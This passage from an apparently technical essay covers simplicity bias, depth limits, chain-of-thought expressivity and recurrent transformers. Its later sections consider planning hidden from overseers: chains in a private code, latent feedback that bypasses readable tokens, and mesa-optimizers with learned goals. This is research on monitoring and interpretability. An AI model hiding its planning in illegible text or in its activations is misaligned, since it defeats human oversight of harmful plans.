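Martin and colleagues allowed seven values for each line gene and eight for the stage gene. They drew all 46,118,408 resulting genotypes and obtained about 9.8 million distinct shapes. A figure with three stages uses only five of the eight line genes, so the other three can take any of their seven values without changing the drawing. This gives $7^3 = 343$ genotypes for the same figure. The figures are symmetrical, so swapping left and right also changes nothing, and the total is 686. For a figure with $g$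 stages, the number of genotypes is approximately

$$N = 2 \times 7^{\,9-2g} \quad \text{for } g \le 4,$$

and just 2 for five stages or more. A random genotype is therefore far more likely to produce a particular simple figure than a particular complicated one. Some bias towards simple figures remained when Martin and colleagues held the number of stages fixed.

They then simulated populations of 500 in which the starting shape could mutate into either of two fitter shapes. One arose about 50 times as often as the other but was less fit. This common shape usually took over the population first, often before the rarer one had appeared. Raising the rarer shape's fitness could not make it appear sooner, and no single mutation could turn the common shape into the rarer one.

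Biomorphs are a toy model, but natural RNA follows a similar pattern. Martin and colleagues cite a comparison of natural and random RNA molecules, all 126 units long, that groups their folded shapes into broad types. The 68 types found in a database of natural RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often, out of about $10^{12}$ possible types. Selection was still needed to find useful molecules, but it acted on a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the possible types.

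### Functions that random weights rarely produce

Two of the biomorph researchers had earlier found the same kind of bias in neural networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them.

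They chose the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact some came up constantly, and the frequencies closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})},$$

where $r$ is a function's rank from most to least common. The formula gives the commonest function a probability of about 1.1 percent. Extended to all $2^{128}$ functions, it implies that the commonest is about 39 orders of magnitude likelier than the rarest, though ten billion samples can reveal only the top part of that range. All the common functions had short descriptions.

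Both studies rely on the same theoretical bound. If $P(x)$ is the probability that random inputs to a map produce the result $x$, and $K(x)$ is roughly the length of the shortest description of $x$, then

$$P(x) \le 2^{-aK(x)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the map. Imagine someone typing at random. Typing "01" five hundred times in a row takes a thousand correct keystrokes, but a 21-character program can print the same string. If the keyboard feeds a computer that runs whatever program arrives, the repetitive string becomes vastly more likely. The bound doesn't prove that any particular map is biased. As *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) notes, it predicts only that a bias, if there is one, will favour simplicity.

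Transformers have a related bias against functions that depend on every part of the input. The standard example is parity, where flipping any bit changes the answer. Parity lies within TC0, and some settings of a transformer's weights compute it, but training rarely finds a solution that also works on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that such settings are isolated, meaning that on long inputs even a tiny change to the weights usually gives a less sensitive function.

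*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proved that random weights have zero probability of computing parity on inputs of every length. Biology has no exact counterpart, because there are finitely many genomes of a given length and a random draw has some chance of producing any one of them. The weights of an actual transformer also have limited precision, so their probability of computing parity would be tiny but might not be zero.

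They describe the functions their theorem covers as "provably unlearnable", which is too strong for inputs of ordinary length. The theorem also covers the function that outputs the first bit, yet Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned it well. The theorem is about a single network that must work at every input length, while the experiments used limited lengths.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) links this bias to the path-finding puzzle from Xu and colleagues' experiments, because changing only the target changes the answer completely. The link is at most suggestive, since parity depends on every bit, while most changes to the puzzle's wrong branches don't affect the answer.

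### Does the bias or gradient descent explain what networks learn?

Valle Pérez and colleagues claimed that the bias towards simple functions is the fundamental reason neural networks do well on new examples, and that gradient descent plays a smaller part. If this is right, whether a network learns to plan may depend mostly on what fraction of the weight settings that fit the training data produce a planner, and a better training method might not help much.

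Researchers can test the claim by guess and check. They draw random weights until a network fits the training examples, then measure how well it does on new ones. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), found that gradient descent did better than guessing. Widening the networks helped gradient descent considerably. Adding layers harmed both methods, so Peleg and Hein attributed that harm to the architecture.

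In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) proved that, for a simplified kind of network, guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. The two studies' results on depth therefore conflict, at least for the networks they examined.

Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples, because random guesses almost never fit more. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further with a method from statistical physics that estimates how many settings of the weights reach each level of accuracy. Their networks had at least 76,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. For the simplest network, on images of handwritten digits, the percentages of new images classified correctly were:

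| Training images | Typical network that fits them | Gradient descent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score 10 percent, so with 30 images the typical fitting network gets less than half of gradient descent's improvement over chance, and with 600 it gets more than four fifths. The gap between the two did not shrink at every step, and for a network with an extra layer it grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture and gradient descent both matter, and that the architecture matters more as the data grow. Their experiments stop at 600 images and use very unusual weights, so it's hard to say how far this applies to language models.

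All these experiments compare networks that already fit the training examples. Finding such a network is a separate problem, and guessing weights at random would be hopeless for a hard planning puzzle. The bias could still help explain why Xu and colleagues' small transformer memorized its training puzzles. Memorizing and tracing the path both fit the examples, and far more weight settings may lead to memorizing than to tracing the path, though none of these studies counted them.

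### Applying the biological tests to a transformer

Biologists can check whether a variant ever arises by causing mutations in the laboratory. In Wagner's example, laboratory mutations produce zebrafish with a single central eye, but the fish die, so selection keeps them out of the wild. Engineers can do something similar by setting a network's weights by hand. Hahn and Rofin report that Chiang and Cholak did this for parity in 2022 and then found that training did not reach a comparable solution, so the failure is a discovery limit. If the usual conjectures are true, no weights would work for lists of card swaps of every length, so that failure is an expressivity limit.

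Looking at variants before any selection also helps. When researchers evolved robot bodies in *Morphological Evolution*, the random first generation was mostly branched, which suggests a bias in the developmental program. Selection later produced more elongated bodies. Kövér and colleagues similarly tested transformers with random weights and found that, on most inputs, flipping a single bit rarely changed the output. This bias persisted after training.

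Training a network on only one task is about as strong as artificial selection can get. Xu and colleagues' models failed at six-step puzzles even when training rewarded nothing else, so lack of reward does not explain the failure. But they succeeded after training on shorter puzzles, which shows that strong selection for a final result can fail without useful intermediate steps.

Dawkins had the same trouble when he tried to recover an insect-shaped biomorph that he had forgotten to save. Martin and colleagues chose a beetle shape and found that the shortest route to it took 13 mutations, with 18 possible mutations at each step. The chance of following one such route at random is $1/18^{13}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-17}$. Selection could find the beetle easily if every correct mutation made the figure fitter. Easy puzzles seem to give a network similarly rewarded steps, though this parallel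 is an inference.

Engineers have the greatest advantage in changing the developmental system, because they can add layers while keeping the data and training method the same. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments, extra layers let networks follow longer lists of permutations, so depth was limiting them. Extra layers did not help Xu and colleagues' small transformer with four-step puzzles, so something other than depth was limiting it.

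Biologists can seldom make such a clean comparison. When researchers screened thousands of mutant fruit flies in the 1980s, they found only a few kinds of change in the flies' segments. Wagner notes that genes, development, the diffusion of molecules and past selection could all have contributed to this narrow range, and that such causes are usually hard to separate.

### Development evolves, but training cannot add a layer

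In biomorphs, a gene sets the number of developmental stages. A mutation can raise that number, and selection can then favour the more complicated figure. The number of layers in a transformer is not one of its weights, so gradient descent cannot add a layer, however much another layer would reduce the error.

Selection can also make variation scarcer. Wagner explains that when selection favours the same phenotype for a long time, a population tends to move into a part of the neutral set where most mutations have no visible effect. A constraint on an organism can therefore loosen or tighten over generations, while the TC0 bound stays the same throughout training.

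Over a longer period, engineers change architectures and keep the ones that work, which is a little like the evolution of development. But engineers can plan ahead, so one who has read the TC0 proof can switch to a recurrent design before any network has failed for lack of depth. Selection cannot favour a new way of developing for benefits that will only appear in a million years. The depth limit is therefore harder to escape through training than a developmental constraint is through selection, but engineers can escape it much more easily by changing the architecture.

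### Slopes and mutations

Mutations arise without regard to what would help the organism, while gradient descent calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the error. For whole populations, the contrast is less sharp. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points out that a standard equation for evolutionary change, due to Russell Lande, is itself a form of gradient ascent:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = G\, \nabla \ln \bar{W}.$$

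Here $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in the population's average traits over one generation, and $\nabla \ln \bar{W}$ is the direction in which average fitness rises fastest. $G$ describes how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together.

A developmental constraint shows up in $G$, the matrix of genetic variances and covariances among traits. Suppose two traits each have a heritable variance of 1 and a genetic correlation of 0.68, the figure for eyespot colour in the butterflies Allen and colleagues studied. If selection pushes each trait upwards with a strength of 1, each changes by $1 + 0.68 = 1.68$ units. If it pushes them in opposite directions with the same strength, each changes by only $1 - 0.68 = 0.32$ units. With a correlation of 1, the same opposing selection would change neither trait.

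A population can become fitter only through the variants it has. Gradient descent works from a single network and calculates the effect of a small change to every weight, including changes that have not yet occurred in any network. In the biomorph simulation, the fitter shape lost because no mutation produced it in time. Gradient descent would not have to wait for a chance mutation to make an improvement that a small change in the weights could bring.

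Training loses this advantage where small changes bring no improvement, as in the path-finding puzzle. It then depends on luck, much as evolution depends on rare mutations. The biological comparison is most useful for this kind of limit on what training can find.

### Brains can take more steps

Animals face a limit similar to the transformer's depth limit, but only when they respond quickly. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, while people can recognise a picture or understand a word within a few hundred milliseconds. The brain must therefore do these tasks in about 100 serial steps or fewer. With more time it can take more steps, because many of its connections carry signals back to earlier areas, where they can be processed further.

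The crows in Boeckle and colleagues' study had five minutes before they chose a tool, enough time for 60,000 sequential steps at five milliseconds each. Nobody knows whether crows use such a delay to deliberate, and noise or forgetting might ruin a long chain of thought well before its end. Still, comparing a handful of possible futures should take far fewer steps.

A cap on serial steps is therefore unlikely to have limited planning in animals. Development may have limited it in some other way, for example by making it difficult to enlarge one part of the brain alone, or the benefits of planning may seldom have outweighed its drawbacks. If a transformer fails to plan because it runs out of layers, most animals never faced the same limit.

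## What does chain-of-thought lift, and is planning in written text internal?

A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can do planning that requires more serial computation than any single forward pass can perform. Whether this planning is internal, and whether the system is a mesa-optimizer, depends on whether we define the planner as the network alone or the network together with its text.

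### One more pass for every token

A written token enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so every layer can process the result recorded in that token. A 62-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens and then gives a one-token answer has run 1,001 passes, so it may have performed up to 62,062 layer computations in sequence.

Each token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, while the activations that produce it consist of thousands of numbers. Later passes can also read those activations through attention, but each layer reads only from the layer below it.

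The row of five cards shows how writing helps. Starting from A B C D E, the model writes C B A D E after the first swap, then C B D A E, C E D A B and A E D C B. Each row depends only on the row before it and one instruction, so a few layers are enough to compute it. A list of 1,024 swaps takes 1,024 rows, far more than the ten rounds a team working in parallel would need, but the network needs no extra layers as the list grows.

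Planning under uncertainty works the same way. To look 30 steps ahead in a world with ten states, a planner has to compute 300 values, one for each combination of state and steps remaining. Each value depends on at most ten others, so a model can start from the last step and write the values one after another.

### What a chain of a given length can do

The main theorems show how a transformer can simulate another kind of computer one token at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer can reproduce any circuit of $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention looks up that gate's inputs among the earlier tokens. The circuit can be any depth, because the number of tokens needed depends only on the number of gates.

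Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine. To find out what is on a square of the tape, the model looks up the last token that wrote there. They also proved a result in the other direction, that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer without taking much longer:

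$$\text{TIME}(t) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2).$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input, $\text{TIME}(t)$ is the class of problems that a Turing machine solves in about $t$ steps, and $\text{CoT}(t)$ is the class that transformers solve with about $t$ written tokens. The tilde means the formula omits logarithmic factors. If $t$ can be any polynomial in $n$, both ends of the formula become P, so transformers with polynomially long chains solve exactly the problems in P.

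| Length of the chain | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or a fixed number of tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most problems that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | Among others, the word problem for permutations of five objects |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues proved that chains of logarithmic length add nothing if the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits. This is because a short text has few possible versions. With a vocabulary of two symbols, a 20-token chain has only $2^{20}$ versions, about a million. For an input of a million tokens, a circuit of polynomial size could examine all of these at once. For each version, it would check in parallel that every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it, and then it would use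 the version that passes. This takes only constant depth. Such a network therefore can't combine $n$ permutations by writing $\log n$ tokens, even though the task takes only about $\log n$ rounds. A thousand passes joined by text can thus do less than one pass through a network a thousand times as deep.

In theory, transformers can always solve more problems with a sufficiently longer chain of thought. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that for chains at least as long as the input, raising the length from $r(n)$ to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ is enough, for any $\varepsilon > 0$. For example, if the input has length $n$, transformers with chains of length $n^{1.1}$ can solve some problem that transformers with chains proportional to $n$ cannot. The result follows from a 1960s theorem that computers can solve more problems given more time, and it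 does not depend on an unproven conjecture.

The last entry in the table, finding an optimal policy for a Markov decision process, is the important one for planning. This problem is P-complete, so a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot solve it in one pass but can with a polynomially long chain of thought. The proof assumes a slightly idealised form of attention, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would usually be impractical. Text also doesn't help much when the number of states is very large, since a million states and 30 steps would take 30 million written values.

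### Dots in place of reasoning

Producing more text does not by itself let a transformer do more serial computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, had a transformer produce a row of dots before its answer. Such filler tokens carry no results from one pass to the next, so the network can process them all at the same time. They make the computation wider but not deeper, and a transformer with polynomially many of them therefore stays in TC0.

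Filler can still help with parallel work. In one task used by Pfau and colleagues, the model must decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero when only the last digit of each sum counts. For example, (3,4), (5,9) and (2,7) do, because 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 and 4 + 9 + 7 = 20. Each filler dot can check whether a third item completes one pair. A four-layer transformer solved this task perfectly with dots but had low accuracy without them, even after five times as many training steps.

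Learning to use the dots was difficult. The network needed training examples with written chains that split the problem into the same parallel pieces. It did not learn to use the dots from chains in which later steps built on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blank tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. This fits the route-finding construction described earlier, in which the blank tokens gave the model room to store routes and the layers carried out the rounds.

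Large models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on small systems of equations. For instance, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model must find 3da − 79, which is 164. Adding filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent and Kimi K2's from 18 to 36 percent.

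The dots seem to give the model more room for the chain it already fits into one pass, which agrees with the theory. This looks like serial reasoning because each equation uses the result of the one before. But when Brauer and colleagues decoded DeepSeek V3's activations with the dots, they found the intermediate values in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before it was written.

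The activations at the dots did affect the answer. Replacing them with those from another problem changed DeepSeek V3's answer in about 35 percent of cases, but produced the other problem's answer in only 6 percent of cases.

### The ceiling of a task

The theorems about chain length show that suitable weights exist. *Ceiling of a Task* asks what a transformer that has already been trained can do without its chain. It defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit (one in TC0) can reach:

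$$\text{ceiling} = \max_{\text{shallow } C} \Pr[\,C(x) = y(x)\,].$$

Here $x$ is a random input and $y(x)$ is the right answer. A fixed number of forward passes is a shallow circuit, so no transformer can exceed the ceiling without a chain of thought that grows with the input. The paper derives three theorems from this, which hold however the transformer was trained.

- Necessity: if something unrelated to the chain's content replaces the chain, such as dots or a restatement of the question, accuracy falls to the ceiling or below.
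- Depth: no shallow procedure can write chains like those of a model that beats the ceiling. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on a task with a ceiling of 2 percent, any shallow imitation must differ from its chains by at least 0.88, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.
- Locality: once the chain is finished, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it, because the model itself needs only one more pass. The serial work happens while the model writes.

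The ceiling measures average accuracy, whereas most results about TC0 concern the worst case. For the 60 permutations in A5, the two are closely connected. Suppose somebody takes a list $g_1, \dots, g_n$, draws random permutations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and replaces the list with

$$g_1 r_1,\quad r_1^{-1} g_2 r_2,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1}^{-1} g_n r_n.$$

Every entry now looks random, but the neighbouring $r$'s cancel and the product is $g_1 g_2 \cdots g_n r_n$. Undoing $r_n$ gives the original answer. A circuit that was right on 60 percent of random lists could therefore solve any list by working on many disguised copies at once and taking the most common answer. So if no shallow circuit solves every list, none can be right on 60 percent of random ones. A stronger result by Miles and Viola from 2013 lowers the limit on accuracy to about 1/60, the same as guessing. This result still assumes that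 TC0 and NC1 are different.

### Removing the chain from small networks

*Ceiling of a Task* reports experiments with small transformers on lists of up to 128 permutations from A5. Networks trained to write the running product after each permutation answered correctly at every length. When this chain of products was replaced, their accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, close to the 0.0167 expected from guessing. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, networks scored 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 without it.

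Other networks answered without a chain but were given the correct running product at every position during training. Networks with two, four and eight layers could track up to about 8, 30 and 110 permutations, respectively. Adding layers raised this limit and lengthening the inputs did not, as one would expect of an expressivity limit.

Some failures in these experiments happened because training did not find a solution, rather than because the networks lacked depth. Networks trained to write only every $k$-th running product had to combine $k$ permutations in each pass, and all of these networks stayed at chance. Four-layer networks can combine about 30 permutations in one pass when training gives them feedback at every position, so the failure for small $k$ was probably a discovery limit. Networks without a chain also reached only 25 percent on a different group of 60 elements, because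 training did not find the shallow solution that would have reached 100 percent.

A drop in accuracy when the chain is replaced is also weaker evidence than it seems that the task requires one. Addition modulo 60 is easy to do in parallel, and networks trained without a chain did it perfectly. Yet networks trained to write a chain for the same task fell to chance when the chain was replaced, because they had learned to take the answer from it.

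The larger models have the same problem. Given A5 problems in words, Qwen3-32B solved 62 percent of lists of four permutations with its full chain of thought and at most 3 percent without it. Combining four permutations in pairs takes two rounds, so a network with dozens of layers has enough depth. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B also failed on the tasks that are easy to do in parallel.

### Removing the chain in mathematics

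Erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of four open reasoning models by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. Their accuracy after erasure was 0.13 to 0.33, and the largest model scored highest. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on the 2024 AIME and by 0.69 on the 2025 AIME.

The researchers also cut Qwen3-32B's chains short on the 2024 AIME and made it answer at once.

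| Share of the chain kept | Accuracy | Share of problems with the answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| 50 percent | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| 75 percent | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model's accuracy was close to the fraction of problems where the remaining text already contained the answer, so the model seldom finished a problem by itself in the last pass. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, since the model could still find the sentence with the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain.

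These results show that the models rely on what they write, but they do not establish that the problems are too serial for one pass, since nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks. *Ceiling of a Task* treats the remaining accuracy as the part that the models solve without serial computation. But the models had learned to reason before answering, so being forced to answer immediately is unusual for them. Another model of the same depth, trained to answer at once, might do better. The theorems are also asymptotic, so they do not give the length at which a particular problem becomes too long for a particular model.

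### Planning on paper is easy to teach

The path-finding puzzle gives a cleaner comparison because its number of steps is known. None of the models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on six-step puzzles learned to solve them in one pass. In a control experiment, the researchers taught models to write the path backwards from the target to the centre before answering. These models solved 20-step puzzles, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

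With written steps, each pass had to trace only one link, and training corrected every link separately. By Bachmann and Nagarajan's way of counting, ten candidate operations for each of 20 steps give $10^{20}$ combinations, but a network with feedback on every step has to try at most $20 \times 10 = 200$ candidates. Models succeeded on longer puzzles after five-step training, which suggests that depth was probably not what stopped them at six steps, so most of the improvement likely came from the feedback.

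In a similar theoretical result, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to follow an object through a list of permutations by writing down each step. If the usual conjecture holds, no fixed-depth transformer can solve this problem in one pass. At first the network could handle lists only a constant factor longer than those it was trained on. Training on its own written solutions then doubled the length it could solve at each stage.

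But in both cases, the training examples contained the steps. The networks in the reinforcement learning experiments on A5 had also trained on written chains first. These studies show that training can teach a network to use a chain, but not that a network would develop one if it were rewarded only for final answers.

### Is the planner the network or the network and its text?

Someone who plans a journey on paper has still planned it. By the same reasoning, the planner is the whole system of network and text, and the text is its working memory. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that a transformer can use each token "as a kind of recurrent state". Reinforcement learning also rewards the system as a unit, for an answer that the model reaches after many passes. If the system includes the text, the depth limit no longer prevents planning, except where a plan needs more text than the model can write.

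The narrower view, which is the definition used here, counts planning as internal only if it happens in the activations. Learning to write a chain of thought adds no layers to a forward pass. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* finds that the opaque serial depth of openly available models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. It also cites a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the depth of the company's current leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

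Separating text from activations matters in practice because people can read text. When Gemma 3 27B writes a chain of 1,000 tokens, it performs at most 11,662 operations between one readable token and the next. If nobody could understand the tokens, the bound would rise to nearly 12 million. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found a smaller version of this effect in a Google model that drafts text and refines it over several rounds. The upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

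Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide whether a step is interpretable. Researchers can test whether the text lets them answer questions about the model's reasoning, or look at what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people should be readable, although training for correct answers could gradually change how the model uses words. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* uses a version of the second approach and deliberately ignores most later training. Its definition therefore counts a chain as interpretable even if reinforcement learning has made it illegible.

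A plan can thus be written out in text that no one can follow. The necessity theorem requires the content of the chain to matter, but that content could be in a private code. The system would then be planning outside its activations, but people still couldn't read the plans, so treating all written planning as external would be misleading if the purpose is oversight.

### What this means for mesa-optimizers

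Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer depends on what happens inside a system, so applying it requires deciding where the system ends. Suppose a model writes down the lengths of two routes and the goal of arriving early, then picks the shorter route. The network and its text together have searched among options. But each forward pass may only have copied a number, added two distances or compared two totals, so perhaps no single pass contained a search.

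If only computation in the network counts as internal, a mesa-optimizer must fit its search into a limited number of layers, which restricts how far ahead it can plan. If the written text counts too, this restriction mostly disappears, and some models that reason in writing may already qualify as mesa-optimizers, provided they also have an objective that came from training. A model that looks for the shortest route because a user asked is planning, but it lacks the learned goal that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

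A model may also search in its text while its objective stays in its weights, which would determine the options it lists and the one it calls best. For example, an agent that had learned to seek red things might list routes to every door in a maze and then find some reason to prefer the red one. Researchers could test for this by editing the goal in the text. If the model followed the new goal, it was probably using the written one, but if it kept choosing red doors, its objective was probably in the weights.

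Counting written text as part of internal planning makes more sense for predicting what a system can do, because a plan works equally well wherever the system made it. The narrower definition, which excludes the text, is more useful for judging whether people could notice a harmful plan in time, as long as they can understand the text.

### Plans copied from people

Language models learn to write by predicting human text, which is full of itineraries, chess commentaries, proofs and arguments about what to do next. A model that predicts such text well will sometimes write plans of its own. These plans are not evidence that training could have discovered planning without the human examples, just as a child's doing long division at school is not evidence that children would invent it.

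Written planning is therefore weak evidence that training discovers planners. Suppose, with invented figures, that language models would almost certainly learn to write plans (95 percent) if training readily discovered planners, and would be nearly as likely to do so (90 percent) if it did not, because they could copy people. Someone who began at 50 percent confidence that training readily discovers planners should then rise only to

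$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51 \text{ percent}.$$

Reinforcement learning could in principle provide better evidence, because it rewards results rather than similarity to human writing. But it usually starts from a model that can already write plans. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes reinforcement learning as searching mostly among kinds of text that pretraining made available, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues think it has so far shaped chains of thought less than pretraining has. In *Ceiling of a Task*, models trained with random rewards depended on their chains in the same way as models rewarded for correct answers, so this dependence did not come from learning which answers were right.

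Language models already plan in writing, so where the skill came from matters little for predicting whether they will. Its origin matters more for networks trained without human text, and for planning inside a forward pass. Human writing contains many finished plans but no record of the brain activity that produced them, so a network cannot learn to plan in its activations by directly copying that activity.

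## What does recurrence inside the network lift?

Recurrence lets a network carry out a longer chain of steps in its activations without producing intermediate text, so it can remove the depth limit on internal planning. The network still has to learn to use the extra steps during training. Recurrent language models have gained only modestly from them so far, and the best evidence that recurrence leads to planning comes from small agents that play a puzzle game.

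### Repeating a block of layers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues described one with 3.5 billion weights in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Its first two layers turn the text into activations $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then starts from a random state $s_0$ and repeatedly computes

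$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}).$$

The block receives $e$ again on every repetition, so the question is always available to it. After $r$ repetitions, two final layers turn $s_r$ into probabilities for the next token. The chain is $4r + 4$ layers long, or 8 for one repetition and 132 for 32 repetitions, but the network stores weights for only eight layers.

The block starts from a fresh state at each new token. It can use earlier tokens through attention, but each repetition normally reads only what the same repetition produced at those tokens, so the extra depth doesn't build up from token to token. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes that repeating a whole forward pass $k$ times between tokens multiplies the opaque serial depth by $k$.

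Geiping and colleagues also proposed a variant that saves memory by letting all repetitions of the loop share one store of earlier results. The first repetition at a new token can then read the output of the last repetition at the previous token. The chain of serial steps can therefore go through the loop again at each token, so its length grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### Carrying a state from token to token

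Recurrent neural networks, or RNNs, were the usual language models before transformers. An RNN layer combines the activations for the current token with a state left over from the previous token, and passes the updated state on to the next. Information can move up to the next layer or across to the next token, but never back down. With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, the longest path has about $L + T$ steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the opaque serial depth at no more than the order of

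$$(L + T)\log D,$$

where $D$ is the number of activations at each position. The logarithm comes from adding up $D$ numbers in pairs.

This is an upper bound, and some networks that carry a state fall far below it. Suppose each token determines one number to multiply the state by and another to add. Doubling the state and adding 1, then tripling the result and adding 2, is the same as multiplying by 6 and adding 5. Any two updates combine into one of the same kind, so 1,024 of them can be combined in pairs over ten rounds, like the card swaps in the earlier example.

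Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, has updates of this sort. When it runs, it carries a state from one token to the next, but *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* assigns it only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer, because a parallel circuit could compute the same result. The same applies to the large open model Kimi K3, which uses somewhat more complicated updates. A state that passes through a nonlinear function at every token generally can't be computed in parallel this way.

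### Returning the last state to the first layer

A transformer normally uses its last layer's activations to choose a token, and only that token goes back into the first layer. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". While the model reasons, it doesn't choose tokens, and its last-layer activations go directly into the first layer as the next input. After a set number of these latent steps, the model returns to producing text.

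The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, introduced, sends back both the token and the activations. If $e_t$ is the token's usual list of numbers and $h_{t-1}$ the last layer's previous state, the next input is

$$(W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

The matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned, $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token thus controls how much of each entry in the returning state gets through. The model still writes ordinary text, and the two extra matrix multiplications add less than 1 percent to the computation needed to produce a token.

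For Coconut's kind of feedback, Brown-Cohen and colleagues multiply the depth of one pass by the number of latent steps, $T_{\text{cot}}$:

$$L\,T_{\text{cot}}\,(\log T + \log D).$$

They assume nobody can interpret the states fed back into the network. We can compare the designs using a network with 60 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, counting only layers and moves between tokens.

| Design | Longest chain between readable steps |
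|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written reasoning | 60 |
| Whole network looped three times per token | 180 |
| RNN with nonlinear updates | 1,060 |
| Last state returned to the first layer | 60,000 |

Wang and colleagues write that their feedback adds no asymptotic depth during decoding, while *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* lists the same design among those that increase depth the most. Both are right, because Wang and colleagues count all serial steps and the other paper counts only the steps between readable tokens. An ordinary transformer and a full-bandwidth transformer both run 1,000 passes in sequence to write 1,000 tokens, so the total number of serial steps is about the same. But in the ordinary transformer, every result that returns to the bottom layer has to pass through a readable token, whereas in the full-bandwidth transformer it can travel alongside the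 token as a list of numbers.

### How many loops a problem needs

A network looped a fixed number of times remains in TC0. Running 60 layers three times gives 180 layers, whatever the length of the input. The network can escape this limit only if the number of loops grows with the size of the problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that very slow growth is enough for some problems. Their route-finding transformer can repeat the same two layers for every round of path doubling, so it needs weights for only 20 layers however large the map is. A map of 128 places takes seven repetitions and one of 2.1 billion places takes 31. (Looping does nothing about the blank tokens that this construction also needs, so a large map would still overflow the model's context.)

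Each loop helps planning under uncertainty less than it helps route-finding. If the earlier 60-layer network ran three times, it could do 90 rounds instead of 30. The limit on route length would then far exceed what any map requires, but a planner in an uncertain world could still look only 90 steps ahead. If loops take little enough compute to repeat hundreds of times, the improvement in planning could still be large.

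### Learning one step instead of many

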